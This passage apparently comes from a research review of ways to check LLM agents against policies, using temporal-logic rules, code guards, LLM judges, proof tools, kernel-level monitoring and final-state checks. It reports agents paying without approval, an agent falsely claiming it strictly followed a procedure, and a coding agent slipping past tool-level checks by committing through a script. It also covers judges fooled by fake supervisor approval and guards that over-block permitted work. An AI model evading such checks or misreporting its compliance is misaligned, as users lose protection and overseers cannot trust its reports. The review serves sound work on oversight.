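| 1 | Searches for chairs | Searches for chairs |
| 2 | Asks about the $139 chair; the user says yes | Pays $139 for the chair |
| 3 | Pays $139 for the chair | Asks about the chair; the user says yes |

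In the passing run, there is no payment at step 1 and the approval comes at step 2, so the formula is true. In the failing run, the agent pays at step 2 before any approval, which makes the formula false, and the approval at step 3 doesn't change that. A harness that evaluates the formula before each call can therefore block the payment. With a rule such as "send a receipt after every payment", or G(pay → F receipt), a missing receipt might still come, so *AgentLTL* checks rules like that only after the run ends.

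Small choices in translating the rule can change which agents pass. With U instead of W, the formula would fail an agent that asked, got a no and bought nothing. *AgentLTL* also defines a shortcut called Before, which compares the first use of one tool with the first use of another and is false if either is missing. Writing the duty to ask as "Before(ask, pay)" would therefore also fail the agent that got a no. Worse, it would again let approval for the chair count for a television bought later.

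The function and the formula above also let the agent pay for the same chair twice on one approval. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes such an error, in which an agent's $15.50 checkout went through twice. Checks on the reply, the actions and their order all passed. Only a check of the final records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### Right answers by the wrong procedure

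*AgentLTL* tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as processing every item in a list and then combining the results. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the correct sequence of calls was always known. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full order of calls. Some of the failed checks may be harmless, since models sometimes ran several steps at once. But a checker that looked only at the final answers would have flagged just 6% of the runs.

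The benchmark combines its checks into a compliance score, the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfied. The score is useful for comparing models but misleading for judging whether a single run complied. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest average score without enforcement, 0.91, yet it failed 38% of the checks on full order. A shopping agent could score 0.9 on a run in which it paid without asking first.

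Blocking forbidden calls with an explanation raised the scores of five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings for four models, because the agents lost the chance to recover. The constraints came from known correct runs, not from a written policy, so these results are little evidence of how well anyone can translate ordinary language into formulas.

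### Translating a policy before deployment

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that translation for an airline's customer-service policy. One language model links each passage of the policy to the tools it affects and writes examples of compliant and forbidden requests. Another turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool, revising the code until it passes the tests or runs out of attempts. The guards then run before every tool call.

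Both steps lost some rules. In the linking step, GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and adding irrelevant text to the policy made the links less accurate. The best guards, written by GPT-4.1, passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had linked the passages and 75% when GPT-4o had. The guards failed more often on tests of permitted actions.

The guards still helped. On 22 tasks in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids, the agent's average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. But a guard that blocks too much can also score well on such tasks.

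Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested guards of this kind on 50 airline tasks, including 26 in which the agent should act. They compared the guards with a language model that read the policy and the whole conversation before each change to a booking. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts:

| Agent | No checker | Code guards | Language model as checker |
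|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With Claude, the code guards made no mistakes on the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. But on the 26 tasks where it should act, the number the agent always got right fell from 13 to 5.

The judges and the code guards had different information, which may explain why the judges appeared to do better. Kang and colleagues report that the guards received the tool call without the conversation, although Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can use both. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, so no checker can apply them from the call alone. If 90% of identical $139 payments follow a yes and 10% don't, a checker that receives only the payment must pass them all or block them all,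 and will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

The language model had the same problem when the researchers hid the conversation from it. On the 26 tasks that required action, the agent's average success rate fell from 26% to zero. So the missing input probably explains much of the guards' poor performance. A structured approval record, like the list in the first example, would give code the fact it needs.

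A judge that reads the conversation can be misled by lies in it. When users falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that the agent handled correctly every time fell from 100% to 87.5%. That was still better than the 75% without a checker.

### Where translations go wrong

Errors in translating a policy into code are easy to miss because the code still runs. Nagarajan and colleagues used code to label customer-service runs as compliant or not, then audited the labels against the policy text. One rule depended on whether the customer had "named" a reservation. The code looked for the exact six-character reservation code, but customers usually describe the trip instead. It also treated a booking through JFK as unnamed when the customer had said "New York". For the spending rule, it added up catalog prices. The code made the same mistakes on every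 similar run, whereas a second team member's errors might have been random.

Writing the rules a second time from the policy text exposed another bug. The original code matched tool calls to results by an identifier that most runs reused, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Nagarajan and colleagues corrected the labels before using them, because the uncorrected labels would have made an accurate judge look worse than it was.

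Translations can also be deliberately stricter than the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses parts of three customer-service policies as 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules forbid more than the policy does, so *LEANGUARD* counts the calls they block separately. An operator should do the same so that its customers don't see calls labeled as violations when the published policy allows them.

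Current models can translate some policies into rules quite well. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline policy into 16 rules in one request, and the rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. That is better than the 75% to 82% from 2025, although the tests were different. So few tests also can't show that the rules cover the whole policy.

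### Extracting facts and proving the rest

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model for reading and a theorem prover for logic. The model breaks a request into small facts to look up in the trace. Code extracts the facts in structured fields, and the model extracts the rest. The system then writes the rule in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and the Z3 solver determines whether the facts satisfy it.

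In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The system extracts the total, the limit and the two dates, then checks

$$750 \le 800 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{flying} \rightarrow \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival}$$

The run meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule, so it fails. That verdict is correct, but the date formula is wrong. The user said the hotel must start *on* the day of arrival, which requires an equals sign. A booking that started on March 18 would leave the user without a room for two nights, and the solver would still prove that it complied.

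Zhou and colleagues tested runs by seven agents on three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model behind every checker. Averaged over the agents, accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe behavior | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench, users' constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers, invented results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

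The "correct" answers in this table also came from language models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The figures therefore measure agreement with a panel of judges, one of which was the model being tested. Since judges on such panels share many of their errors, FormalJudge may be better or worse than the table suggests.

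Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to mathematical proof. That seems doubtful for a finished run, because checking whether 750 is at most 800 doesn't require a theorem prover. Breaking the request into small questions may account for most of the gain. They acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from breaking up the request and extracting the facts. The proof guarantees only that the verdict follows from those facts and the formula.

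### Checks in the operating system

A check on tool calls can miss what a tool does after it starts. If a policy requires running the tests before committing (saving a version of the code), a coding agent can write a script that commits and then run it. The log records only a call to run a script, which looks harmless. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the commit is visible whichever program starts it.

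They first examined the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies. They sorted these by what a checker would need:

| What the check needs | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One action | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
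| Several actions, in order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

In principle, software could check 83% of these policies, but only about a quarter of those named the exact files or commands. Checking the rest required knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs "the full test suite". These are also rules for programmers, who tend to write about files and commands, so a shopping agent's policy would probably require more judgement.

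ActPlane handles the last two rows of the table. A GPT-5.5 agent translated all 607 of those policies into rules that compiled, at about three cents each. To test the rules, Zheng and colleagues picked 38 and generated 190 runs, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane's rules detected 77% of the violations, while the tool-level checkers, including a language model that approved or rejected each call, detected 34% to 40%.

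The paper's main score counts an outcome as correct if the agent obeyed after a warning or completed a compliant run without wrongful interference. ActPlane got 75.8%, compared with 45% to 49% for the tool-level checkers. An LLM judged the outcomes, and humans spot-checked some of them. ActPlane's errors included 18 false alarms in 76 compliant runs, 17 of them caused by rules that were too broad. After the translating agent saw the 28 failures on violating runs, it revised its rules and fixed 26. The revised rules were tested on those same runs, so the improvement on new runs could be smaller.

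ActPlane can also track data. It labels any program that reads a file of secrets, passes the label on to whatever that program influences, and can block labeled programs from connecting to the network. This is close to what a ban on sharing credentials requires, but a shopping agent has to send the user's password to the shop to log in, so the rule needs an exception for that shop's website. ActPlane also doesn't inspect file contents, and in a separate safety test it missed some harmful chat messages and changes inside online services.

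### Code and judges on the same runs

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison between code checks and an LLM judge. It contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code to check each result. People labeled the finished runs of 120 tasks. The code agreed with them on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge using the same checklist agreed with them on 95.

This test measures whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they followed a policy. The judge also worked from screenshots and the agent's steps, while the code read the application's internal data. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two separate cells, the data is different but the screenshot looks almost the same. A judge that could query the data might have done better, as judges with tools did in other tests. The choice of tasks also favored code, because Wei and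 colleagues excluded 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check. For example, code couldn't check whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

The code needed a lot of debugging to become this accurate. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of a language-model judge in 450 trial runs, investigated the 159 disagreements, and found that the code was wrong in 76 of them. An automated process fixed 68 of these errors, and the code's agreement with people on the 120 tasks rose from 85% to 94%. Before those repairs, the code was only about six points ahead of the judge. A judge may therefore be most useful for finding bugs in the checking code.

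*AgentLTL* reports a comparison whose result looks much worse, but it measures something different. Agents had to say where certain functions were defined in 16 software projects. A formal rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool output. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the trace and decided whether it supported every claim. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.09.

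The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. At those rates, they would agree about 75% of the time by chance. The published numbers imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so the judge accepted more answers that failed the rule than answers that passed it. This contradicts what *AgentLTL* concludes, which is that the judge treated the rule as necessary but not sufficient, accepting only answers that passed the rule and rejecting some of those.

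Nobody labeled these runs by hand, so we can't tell whether the rule or the judge was right more often. The rule has a loophole, since a refusal contains no names to check and passes automatically. The kappa of 0.09 shows that this rule and this judge measured different things, but not how well either would check whether an agent asked before paying.

### Checking the final state

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents the most realistic code-only test of whether agents follow company policies. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in a simulated company with files, email, chat and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. At the end, Python functions inspect the files and services. Of the 824 checks, 592 look for required results and 232 for forbidden ones.

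A run passed only if it passed every check. In July 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its runs, and most other frontier models passed fewer than 25%. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed check, the pass rate of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the failed check was often an important one, such as a required approval.

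In one task, the handbook required a laboratory test from the last six months. The test on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Code that compares the test date with the six-month cutoff catches this error every time.

The checks also test prohibitions by counting records. In a scheduling task, the calendar starts with 283 events and the agent should add three interviews. The code requires that the calendar end with exactly 286 events and that the numbers of emails and tickets stay the same. This catches many unwanted changes without anyone having to list them. It wouldn't catch an agent that only read something private, or that changed a record and changed it back.

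Checks on the final state also can't show the order of events unless the services record it. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that help patients deal with insurers and clinics, checks both results and procedure. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required results in 81.6% of cases, but only 52.5% of its runs also satisfied the rules on permissions, evidence and prohibited actions.

An operator can't easily copy the method of Panavas and colleagues for ordinary traffic, because experts wrote checks for each task, revised them over repeated trial runs, and knew the correct result in advance. The 36.2% is the agent's score, and the paper doesn't measure how often the checks themselves are wrong.

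### What code leaves over

Researchers who check policies with code generally set aside the clauses that code can't handle. *LEANGUARD* covers only the part of each policy that tools can enforce. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) covers only rules with objective criteria, which people picked by hand. A result such as "no violations" therefore applies only to the selected clauses, and an operator that publishes it should list the omitted clauses.

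Some clauses are left over only because the checker lacks a fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases where the right verdict depends on company records that the agent never saw. Code can check these clauses if it has access to those records.

Other clauses depend on what someone meant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes airline rules that depend on the customer's stated reason for canceling, so the software has to interpret that reason before it can apply the rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses code to check fixed constraints and an LLM judge for questions of meaning.

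For the shopping agent, the division has to be finer than one method per promise:

| Question | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the purchase cost more than $100? | Code | The total that the shop charged, and a decision on whether shipping counts |
| Did the user approve this purchase first? | Code | An approval button that records the item, price and time |
| Does "sure, if it's the blue one" approve the $139 chair? | Judge, then a person if unclear | The full conversation |
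| Did the password or card number go to an unapproved address? | Code | A record of all outgoing data before encryption, and a list of approved addresses |
| Did the agent give away a password through a hint? | Judge | The text of every outgoing message |
| Did the chair meet the user's stated budget and size? | Code | The product data and the user's limits in structured form |
| Did the agent describe the alternatives fairly? | Judge | The search results and the agent's message |
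| Did the recommendation serve the user? | Human review | The user's needs, and the operator's commissions |

The operator can make some questions on this list easier to check by changing the product. An approval button removes most of the need to interpret replies, but it adds a tap for the user. A rule such as "recommend the cheapest chair that meets the user's stated requirements" would make the last question checkable too, but the operator would then be promising something different. The cheapest chair might be uncomfortable, so an agent could follow the rule fully and still serve a user who cared about comfort badly.

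Code can still help the human reviewer with that question. The operator could repeat the same shopping requests with the sellers' commissions swapped and count how often the recommendation switches to the seller who now pays more. If it often does, the agent has a problem that the reviewer couldn't find in any single log. If it doesn't, the reviewer can rule out commission as a motive but still has to decide whether the chair was a good recommendation.
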